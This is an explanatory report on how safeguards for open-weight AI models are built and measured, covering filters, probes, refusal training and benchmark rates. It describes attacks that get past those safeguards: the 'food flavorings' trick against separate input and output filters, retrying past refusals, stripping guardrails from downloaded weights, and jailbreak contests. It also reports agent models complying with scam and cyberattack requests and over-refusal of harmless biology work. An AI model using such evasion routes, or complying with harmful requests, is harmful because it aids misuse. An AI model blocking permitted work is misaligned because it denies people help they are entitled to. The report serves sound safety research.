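# Measuring how often open-weight AI models stop harmful outputs, and thresholds for releasing them

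## Open-weight models and the safeguards they ship with

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its code and training data are public. The best known are large language models, which also power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers equip these models with safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as with a biological weapon or a break-in to a computer network. Developers also test these safeguards and publish how often they work. If a model runs only on the developer's own machines, the published figure applies, roughly, to every conversation with it. For an open-weight model, the figure applies to the copy the developer tested, and anyone who downloads the model can change their own copy. Knowing which safeguards are included in the download therefore helps in deciding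 how to measure them and how well they should work before a developer publishes the weights.

### Weights and where they run

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. What the model learns, including grammar and chemistry, is stored in those numbers. Amazon published Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights, on December 1, 2026. According to TrustList's directory entry *Ergo launch*, the download is between 626 gigabytes and 2.22 terabytes, depending on numerical precision, so the whole model fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running it at a useful speed takes a server with several specialized chips, which people can rent.

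Most users never handle a model's weights. They type a request into a website or app, which sends it to a company's data center and returns text. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, defines a closed-weight model as one whose parameters are private and which people can use only through interfaces the developer controls.

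Releasing a model's weights does not make it open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the usual definition of open source requires. This distinction hardly matters for safeguards, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

People have good reasons to want open-weight models. When introducing Ergo, Amazon (2026) said that customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. AISI adds that a provider cannot change or retire a model that somebody else is running, and that some safety research, including work by one of its own teams, needs access to the weights. In a 2024 report, the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, listed confidentiality as a benefit because users need not share their data with a third party. The same confidentiality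 prevents third parties from noticing misuse.

### A harmful request to a hosted service

Suppose someone asks a hosted model how to make a virus spread more easily between people. Before the model answers, an input filter can check the request. A safety filter like this is a classifier, a separate model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running side by side, each for one kind of violation. When one detects a violation, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply entirely.

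If the request gets past the filter, the model itself may decline because of refusal training. After the model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further on harmful and harmless requests and rewards it for declining the harmful ones. The tendency to decline is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, not in a separate switch or list of forbidden words. A company that hosts its model can also vary this tendency by user, but only if someone keeps track of users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to draw a more cautious line for users flagged as potentially high risk, so that it covers more requests with both legitimate and harmful uses.

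If the model answers anyway, an output filter can still read the reply and block it. Anthropic's earlier filters examined requests and replies separately, and attackers in its tests exploited this by having the model write "food flavorings" where it meant chemical reagents, so the reply looked innocent on its own. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a single classifier that fixes this by reading the reply together with the request. This took 50% more computing power, so Anthropic first screens exchanges with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text). Only exchanges that look suspicious to the probe go on to the more computationally demanding check. The finished system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, and in a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

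The last safeguard is account monitoring, which covers more than a single exchange. Anthropic summarizes interactions and reviews the summaries for each account, because some misuse, such as an automated propaganda campaign, is visible only across many interactions. It can then warn the user or close the account, and it tries to stop people from opening fraudulent new ones. OpenAI also monitors every session in which GPT-6 Astra uses outside tools, mainly to catch misbehavior by the model rather than the user.

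*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a real case similar to the imagined one. A user asked Claude for help with a grant application for research that would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, with attention to how easily it spreads and how well it evades the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. A grant application looks very different from an open request for a weapon, which suggests why a company might want to check a user's activity more than once. Because the exchange took place on Anthropic's servers, the company could study it afterwards and describe it publicly so that competitors and governments could watch for similar requests.

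### The same request to a downloaded copy

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own server, no filter checks the requests or the replies unless that person installs one. The model may still refuse a request, since refusal training is part of the weights. The developer has no account to close and receives no record of the exchange. The companies behind open-weight models "have no idea how they're being used", according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

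Only one of the four steps remains, and anyone who holds the weights can train it away, often easily. Even when left in place, it can be weak. When AISI tested the hacking skills of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form). The testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. Account monitoring on a hosted service is meant to catch repeated attempts like these, but no provider is monitoring a model run on a private server.

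Some developers publish a safety filter alongside the weights, but it is a separate program that users don't have to run. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, AISI acknowledges that users can trivially disable such add-ons, but still considers them worthwhile because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and give other companies ready-made safeguards to build into products. This seems right, but a filter won't stop someone who has a reason to leave it off.

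Meta made the same division with Muse Spark Open, published in October 2026, building safeguards into the weights where it could and leaving filters to others. The model card, quoted in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), describes additional safety training to make the model harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails". It also recommends that anyone deploying the model add guardrails suited to their own purpose. Meta's license binds users to an acceptable use policy, but it relies on legal enforcement, and Lambert expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

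Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, and Amazon itself serves Ergo on Bedrock, its cloud service for AI models. A host can put filters around an open-weight model, as it can around a closed one. But TrustList lists Ergo on Bedrock with zero data retention, which presumably leaves little for anyone to review later. The host's filters also cover only its own customers, so someone with a harmful purpose can choose whichever route has the fewest checks.

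It is hard to know how many people run open models with the safeguards removed. Vicens's January 2026 Reuters article, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, reported on thousands of servers running open models outside the controls of the big platforms. The researchers found hundreds of instances in which someone had removed the guardrails. They also warned that criminals could commandeer these servers, and so would not need their own hardware. If the hundreds are close to a full count, most operators had left the original safeguards in place. That is a reason to care about how the as-shipped model (the released weights before anyone has modified them) behaves, even though its behavior doesn't show what a determined person can get.

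### Why release cannot be undone

When Anthropic learned of the food-flavorings trick, it could build a better filter and install it on its own servers. From then on, every request ran through the new filter, whether or not users wanted it to. If the problem had been worse, the company could have withdrawn the model.

A developer of an open-weight model cannot fix or recall copies that people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version, but the flawed one stays on other people's drives, and those who want the flaw will keep it and can pass it on. The NTIA pointed out that both the original weights and modified versions are easy to distribute. AISI concludes that open release of models with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

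AISI notes that halting downloads still slows the spread of a harmful model, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Both measures work best on people without bad intentions, because ordinary users move to the newer model, while misusers have no reason to switch if the old one serves them well. A developer can do more before release by first offering the model as a hosted service, monitoring how people use it, and publishing the weights later.

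A company that hosts its model can fix weak filters soon after launch, but one that publishes weights has to find the weaknesses before release because it can't change copies that people have already downloaded. It also has to allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet, since methods for getting around safeguards will keep improving.

### The leading open-weight models in late 2026

All this matters more because open-weight models are capable. In early December 2026 the strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face a month earlier (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model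 available to the public. A closed model had first reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The other leading open-weight models are Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral.

The gap depends heavily on the task. The table gives scores from Amazon, most from its own runs, on tests of software engineering (DeepSWE) and scientific work (Terminal-Bench Science). Each score is the percentage of tasks a model solves on its first try.

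| Model | Weights | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 77.9 | 35.7 |
| Ergo | Open | 74.2 | 21.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 69.5 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | 59.1 | 3.1 |
| Muse Spark Open | Open | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 71.2 | 67.9 |

The best open-weight model scores higher than both closed models on the coding test but solves only about half as many tasks as they do on the science test.

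For misuse, cyberattack skills are a more telling comparison. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) give that lag for GLM-5.3 as of October, before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. AISI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A model half a year behind can still be dangerous. In an experiment reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. AISI treats the lag as a few months for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

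## What an interception rate measures

Developers often summarize their safeguards with one percentage, such as "blocks 95% of attacks". Two developers can both report 95% after counting quite different things. The percentage also leaves out how many harmless requests the safeguards block, which is the main drawback for ordinary users.

### Three rates from one table

Suppose a tester sends a model a batch of requests, some harmful and some harmless, and sorts the results into four groups.

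| | Stopped | Got through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | a | b |
| Harmless requests | c | d |

A harmful request counts as stopped if no harmful output reached the user. A harmless request counts as stopped if the model refused it or a filter blocked it. The tester can then calculate three rates:

- The interception rate is a / (a + b), the share of harmful requests that ended without a harmful output reaching the user.
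- The residual rate is b / (a + b), which equals one minus the interception rate.
- The false alarm rate is c / (c + d), the share of harmless requests that the safeguards stopped.

A model that refuses everything has an interception rate of 100%, but its false alarm rate is also 100%, so nobody would use it. An interception rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the false alarm rate.

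Papers use other names for these figures. The "attack success rate" is the residual rate in a test made up of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safeguards. The meaning of "refusal rate" depends on the requests being tested. For harmful requests, it is close to the interception rate, though a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing useful. For harmless requests, it is the false alarm rate. For real traffic, which nobody has sorted into harmful and harmless requests, it is (a + c) divided by the total number of requests.

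A filter can also trigger too late to prevent harm. Some filters read a reply as the model writes it and cut it off partway, after the user has seen the beginning. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), Anthropic's first paper on its filters, reports a test for this on about 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts. The system blocked 96.7% of them, but in 117 of those cases the part already shown was harmful by itself. Counting those as failures lowers the interception rate to about 95.5%.

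The interception and false alarm rates usually rise and fall together. A filter gives each exchange a score, and the developer sets a cutoff score at which the filter blocks. A lower cutoff stops more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes setting the cutoff so that the filters also block requests that are probably benign, as a "safety margin". After researchers at Amazon found a way past the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The new filter also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The 99% figure covers only this technique, so it can't be compared with an interception rate for attacks in general.

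False alarms can also fall heavily on one group of users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), that version blocked almost all biology queries, so a biology student would have had a much higher false alarm rate than a programmer. An update in August cut the biology blocks by about 85%.

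### Combining refusal training with a filter

If a model has both refusal training and a filter, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it. Let r be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and f the share of the remaining harmful requests that the filter catches. The combined interception rate is then

1 − (1 − r)(1 − f).

If a model receives 10,000 harmful requests and refusal training stops 95% of them, 500 remain. If the filter then catches 80% of those, 100 get through, so the interception rate is 1 − 0.05 × 0.20, or 99%.

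The calculation requires measuring f on the 500 requests that the model failed to refuse. A developer who tests the filter on all 10,000 may get a much higher f, because most of those requests are blunt ones that the model would refuse anyway and that a filter also catches easily. The 500 that remain probably include the best-disguised ones. Suppose the filter catches 80% of all 10,000 but only 40% of those 500. Then the model gives 300 harmful answers, three times the 100 that the 80% figure would predict, although the interception rate is only two percentage points lower, at 97% instead of 99%.

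Two safeguards are most useful together when they make different mistakes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's follow-up paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared three classifiers on jailbreak attempts. Two were separate language models of different sizes, and the third was a probe of the main model's activations. The two language models tended to rate the same attempts as suspicious, while the probe's ratings matched the larger model's less closely. Pairing the probe with the larger model stopped more attacks than pairing the two language models, even though the probe takes almost no computation to run. All three were trained on similar data, so the difference probably comes from their inputs.

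If the original example also included 990,000 harmless requests, for a million in total, and the false alarm rate were 0.5%, the safeguards would block 4,950 harmless requests and 9,900 harmful ones. A third of all blocked requests would be harmless. That share depends on how common harmful requests are. If only 1,000 of the million were harmful, the same safeguards would block 990 of them and 4,995 harmless ones, so about five in six blocked requests would be harmless.

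The same arithmetic affects refusal rates measured on real traffic. In the original example, the safeguards block 14,850 of a million requests, or about 1.5%, three times the false alarm rate. The two rates are close only when harmful requests are much rarer than false alarms.

### Requests, conversations, users and completed tasks

The formulas work for any unit, but the choice of unit can change the result. Suppose 100 people each want to carry out a harmful task that requires ten answers. Each person requests the ten answers over two conversations, five in each. Of the 1,000 requests in total, ten receive harmful answers. The table gives the interception rate if ten different people receive one harmful answer each, and if one person receives all ten.

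| What the tester counts | Ten people get one answer each | One person gets all ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 99% | 99% |
| Conversations | 95% | 99% |
| Users | 90% | 99% |
| Completed tasks | 100% | 99% |

If a model fails to stop ten harmful outputs, the interception rate per request is the same whether they go to ten users or to one. When they go to ten users, the safeguards look worse counted by user, because more people got something they shouldn't have, but better counted by completed task, because nobody got enough to finish. Which unit matters depends on the harm. One answer may be enough for a simple scam, whereas making a weapon takes many steps.

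Anthropic's filter research focuses on weapons, so it mostly looks for "universal jailbreaks", single methods that work on the great majority of questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that novices need such a method because they can't tell when an answer is wrong and need help with most of the steps.

They illustrate this with a simple model of a task in which every step must succeed. A novice completes each step 95% of the time with fully detailed answers and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on the best result in a contest to break the filters, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest. The chance of completing a step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 77%. For a 50-step task, the chance of finishing falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) without safeguards to about 2 in a million (0.77⁵⁰) with them.

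The contest counted an answer with half the detail as a success for the attacker. By that standard, the interception rate per request in this example is zero, even though almost nobody finishes the task. That low completion rate depends heavily on the assumption that steps are independent. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real novice could often recover from a bad answer by asking another question, so the true protection is likely much smaller.

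Published figures mix these units. Fable 5's "less than 5%" is a share of sessions, while Anthropic's 0.05% refusal rate for the filters on an earlier model is a share of queries. A filter that blocked 0.05% of queries at random would trigger at least once in about 5% of 100-query sessions, so the apparent hundredfold difference could come from the units alone. Fable 5's filters also cover more subjects, so the two figures would be hard to compare even in the same unit.

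The count also depends on what happens after a filter triggers. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answers requests that Fable 5's filters flag. Through the API, which outside testers mostly use, the same flag produced an outright refusal, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026). A tester who counts only refusals would therefore find many more through the API than in the apps.

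Some developers report results separately for several units, which can show differences that would not appear in a single combined score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, separates single requests from longer conversations. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations.

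### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has documented its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, in unusual detail. Their training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden. For chemical weapons, the list allows explaining high-school chemistry and forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers in each category. Anthropic then produces variations by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the result.

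Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype with separate input and output filters in a contest with cash prizes. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of key facts that an unguarded model would give. Over more than 3,000 estimated hours, participants sent in 113 reports, and none got answers to all ten questions with even half the unguarded model's detail. Four reports contained a successful jailbreak for the hardest question, and over 30 contained one for the easiest.

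The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, so nobody could have used it in a product. Still, the contest provided realistic attacks for measuring each safeguard's contribution. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the contestants' prompts through the model, adding one safeguard at a time. The table's last column, calculated from their rounded attack success rates, corresponds to f in the formula above.

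| Safeguards in place | Attack success rate | Share of remaining attacks that the new safeguard stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | – |
| Refusal training | 14% | 13% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% | 86% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% | 75% |

Without safeguards, 84% of the attacks failed. Sharma and colleagues think this is because contestants had changed the questions so much to get past the filters that the answers no longer contained the harmful information. An interception rate of 84% can therefore mean that the attacks were poor, so measuring the safeguards' effect requires a baseline without them. The contestants were also trying to beat a guarded system, so the 13% for refusal training is weak evidence of how it handles plainly worded requests.

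For their second test, Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version of the filters, aimed at chemical weapons. They assembled jailbreak attempts automatically and kept only those that worked on a model without safety training, to exclude attacks that would have failed anyway. The test set contained 5,681 attempts built with techniques that were not in the filters' training data. Refusal training alone stopped 14% of them, and adding the filters raised this to over 95%.

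Anthropic gives the corresponding attack success rates as 86% and 4.4%. The filters thus caught about 95% of what refusal training had let through (f), and the whole system stopped 95.6% of all attempts. The two percentages are close because refusal training blocked so few attempts. With a higher refusal rate they would be far apart, and a reader would need to know which one the developer was quoting.

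In a sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic, the practical version increased the share refused by 0.38 percentage points. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader list of forbidden subjects, the system refused about 1.7% of real traffic. The improvement from the prototype's 44% to the practical version's 0.38 points therefore came partly from better filters and partly from covering fewer subjects.

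### The successor

Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's next generation of filters with the older type by having testers attack four designs, using eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The table gives the results, with compute use shown relative to the older filters.

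| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Real traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter reading both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then large filter | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final design, in the last row, had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query and needed by far the least compute. Its testers spent about 1,700 hours and found no attack that got the model to answer all eight questions. That is good evidence that the filters are hard to beat, though a comparison based on one or two discoveries is unreliable. Contests can also miss attacks, since nobody in the contest found a universal jailbreak for the design with a small and a large filter, but experts working outside it did, with considerable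 effort and automated tools.

Finding one vulnerability in 198,000 queries indicates how hard it is to find a broadly useful attack. It does not mean the residual rate is 1 in 198,000. The query count includes every message the testers sent, even early experiments, but only an attack method that worked on most of the questions counts as a vulnerability. A query that extracted one harmful answer without leading to such a method is therefore not counted as one. Someone who already has such a method could succeed on most attempts.

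Anthropic reports that the final design refuses harmless queries at a rate of 0.05%, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the proportion of all queries refused, including harmful ones, so the false alarm rate may be slightly lower. The two figures also use different units, since 0.05% is a share of queries and 0.38% is a rise in the share of conversations refused. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older type of filter by query on real traffic, it refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The saving in compute is much more impressive than the reduction in refusals.

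All these results concern models that Anthropic hosts. The final design guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 on servers where users could not switch the filter off. When someone runs a downloaded copy without a filter, f is zero and the interception rate equals r. In the worked example, the rate falls from 99% to 95%, and 500 harmful requests get through instead of 100. In Anthropic's test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts, the rate would fall from over 95% to 14%, even if the user left the refusal training untouched.

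## Choosing test requests and judging harmful outputs

In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which reports two very different results for the open-weight model's hacking safeguards. When CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, the model refused most of them. It refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack without stating a malicious purpose.

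Both results are accurate, but someone who saw only one would misjudge the model. An interception rate depends on the requests a tester chooses, how hard the tester pushes after a refusal, and the grader, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful.

### Choosing the requests

Researchers built several of the standard tests in 2024. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues made HarmBench to compare attacks and defenses on one fixed list of harmful behaviors, such as cybercrime and help with chemical weapons. Souly, Lu and colleagues followed with StrongREJECT, which has 313 forbidden requests and a grader that scores how specific and convincing each answer is, because they had noticed that many jailbreaks get a model to answer but make the answer nearly worthless. Cui, Chiang and colleagues built OR-Bench to measure false alarms, using 80,000 harmless requests that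 sound harmful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* has a similar purpose but only 450 requests, some of which are harmless but sound dangerous, while others are similar requests that are unsafe.

People run the same benchmark in different ways, so two published HarmBench scores may have only the requests in common. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original test applies 16 attack methods to requests for 400 harmful behaviors and grades the replies with its own classifier. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the same requests without an attack and uses a different grader.

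Safety scores also depend heavily on the subject of the requests. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average safety score of 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. A test with equal numbers of both would give these models an average of 60%, while a test with nine misinformation requests for each privacy or impersonation request would give them about 89%.

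The format of test requests also affects the results. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that models that generally coped with harmful combinations of text and images did much worse on memes whose harmful meaning depends on cultural knowledge, with scores as low as 44%.

CAISI's hacking tests differed mainly in how openly the requests stated a harmful purpose. Defenders also build working attacks, for example to find out whether a flaw is serious, so a model that refused all such work would be less useful to them. Many testers avoid this problem by using only requests with no legitimate purpose. That makes grading easier, but a sensible attacker will leave out the malicious purpose, so a high interception rate on blatant requests is weak evidence about that attacker. CAISI's ten tasks are also a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would refuse none of ten about 6% of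 the time.

Testers can also collect requests that people have really made. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, searched 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 dangerous requests that a model should refuse, involving cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Arena gave these requests to 15 open-weight models working as agents, which could use tools and take actions as well as write replies. The models ran in a sandbox with no network connection. On average, they complied with scam requests 18.9% of the time and with cyberattack requests 11.6% of the time. Real requests show what people ask for, but they probably include few from the rare, skilled attackers who could do the most damage.

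### Applying pressure

Arena ran each request five times on each model. The models complied in about 15% of single runs. When Arena counted a request as a failure if the model complied in any of the five runs, the average failure rate rose to 28.8%. The same results therefore give an interception rate of about 85% per run or 71% per request.

| Model | Complied, single run | Complied at least once in five runs |
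|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 3.6% | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.4% | – |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 44.2% | 68.3% |
| Average of 15 models | 15% | 28.8% |

If M3.1 Flash had a 44.2% chance of complying with each request, five runs would produce at least one success about 95% of the time (1 − 0.558⁵). The real figure is 68.3%, so the model must refuse some requests much more reliably than others. Testers therefore have to measure the effect of repeated attempts, because they can't calculate it from the single-run rate alone. The repeated-attempt figure is more realistic for a downloaded model, since no provider is watching for repeated requests, although the choice of five attempts is arbitrary.

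CAISI also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective. GLM-5.2 resisted them moderately well, and in both hacking and biology the jailbreaks often reduced the relevant detail in its answers. StrongREJECT's grader was built to detect this loss of detail, which a tester would miss by counting only whether the model answered.

Stronger attacks can give very different results. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, 64% to 100% of the time in simulated hacking tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their results don't show that GLM-5.3 is easier to jailbreak than GLM-5.2, because they used different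 requests and attacks from CAISI's.

Some testers report how much it costs to break a model's safeguards. The nonprofit FAR.AI estimated this cost for an attacker who wants reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. A cost is easier to interpret than a success rate on an arbitrary set of attacks, because readers can compare it with an attacker's budget. It still depends on the tester's skill, and it falls when somebody publishes a better attack.

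Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, this is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would break GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards about half the time. Arena's results suggest that attempts are far from independent, so the real chance over 50 attempts could be lower, but 1.4% is clearly not a persistent attacker's chance of success.

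### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

On December 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, combined five refusal tests into one score, the Safety Index. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces the index with charts covering 56 models, including a separate ranking for open-weight ones. Four of the tests are versions of public ones: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and checks whether models still refuse when faced with common attack techniques.

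*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of how such tests have developed since 2024. Experts wrote its 500 adversarial requests about national security and public safety. Each request has its own four to seven yes-or-no questions, so the grader checks the answer for particular harmful content instead of forming a general impression. According to Scale Labs, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, a panel of language models grades the answers, and each adversarial request has a harmless counterpart to test for over-refusal.

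The Safety Index also uses harmful and harmless requests of the same type. Its score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers (one minus the false alarm rate). Artificial Analysis gives the first share more weight because the harms are serious.

The choice of weights can change which model ranks first. The table below compares two imaginary models using a simple weighted average, with illustrative weights rather than those of the index.

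| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with equal weights | Score if refusals count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 98% | 80% | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| Permissive | 90% | 95% | 92.5 | 91.7 |

The permissive model scores higher with equal weights, and the cautious one scores slightly higher when refusals count double. But the permissive model lets through five times as many harmful requests, and the cautious one turns away four times as many harmless ones. Someone choosing between them would learn more from these two separate rates than from either combined score.

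Artificial Analysis limited the first version of its index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This makes the scores easier to defend, but readers can probably infer little from them about requests like CAISI's ten hacking tasks, which GLM-5.2 carried out without objection.

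### Comparing open and closed models

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services and runs open-weight models locally without safety filters. It says this simulates how a motivated actor could approach each model. In its safeguard tests, CAISI likewise used closed models with the filters the public gets, and ran downloaded copies of the Chinese models on its own servers with no filters added. It notes that testing the Chinese companies' hosted services might have given different results.

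If an open and a closed model refuse equally well, the closed one will still have a higher interception rate in such a test, because its filter catches some of what the model lets through. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst in another recent comparison. Such a ranking can't show by itself whether closed models refuse better or only have better filters.

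Whether the comparison is fair depends on what a reader wants to know. A company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filter will get a lower residual rate than the local test suggests, so the ranking may lead the company to reject a suitable model. Testing without the filter makes sense for someone worried about misuse, because an attacker would also leave it off.

But for misuse, the test if anything overstates how safe open-weight models are. A motivated person who has the weights can remove the refusal training as well as the filter, but Artificial Analysis leaves the refusal training in place. CAISI did the same and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. For closed models, a short test also leaves out most of the benefit of account monitoring, which can stop someone who keeps trying. Both omissions make the difference between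 open and closed models look smaller than it is for a determined attacker.

A fuller comparison would test closed models with and without their filters, and open-weight models with and without the filters their developers recommend. Outsiders usually can't switch off a closed model's filters, so testing it without them requires the developer's cooperation. Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the API from refusals by the model, which partly separates the effects of the two, but it can't show how the model would have responded to requests the filter blocked.

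### Refusals and harmful outputs

A model may do something harmful before it refuses. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model took an action before finally refusing. A grader that read only the last message would count these cases as successes for the safeguards. What the model does first seems to matter, since models that used a tool straight away complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. 凤凰网科技 doesn't say how much harm the early actions would have done, and some may have been as minor as opening a file.

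An answer can also be useless to the person who asked for it. *The Safety Divide*, a report by ADL, an American organization that fights antisemitism, describes asking models for the addresses of synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops. Google's Gemma-3 answered with little objection, but nearly all of the addresses were wrong. ADL counted the answer as harmful because the model was willing to give it. Counting it this way is reasonable for a test of willingness, but it would overstate how much the answer helped an attacker.

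OpenAI made this distinction part of its training for GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues begin with two requests for the same electrical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material at a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had refusal training, answered the first fully and refused the second entirely. Its response depended on the apparent intent of the request, even though the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

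Yuan and colleagues instead train the model to judge what it is about to say. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full, to give only general information when details would be dangerous, and to decline with an explanation and alternatives when even general information would be unsafe. During reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and gets a numerical reward for each, the reward is

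r = h × s,

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer that seriously violates the policy gets s = 0 and therefore no reward, however helpful it is. A flat refusal might get s = 1 but h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview with useful alternatives might get s = 1 and h = 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. Helpfulness includes how well an answer serves the user's underlying goals, which is why a good refusal can earn more than a curt one.

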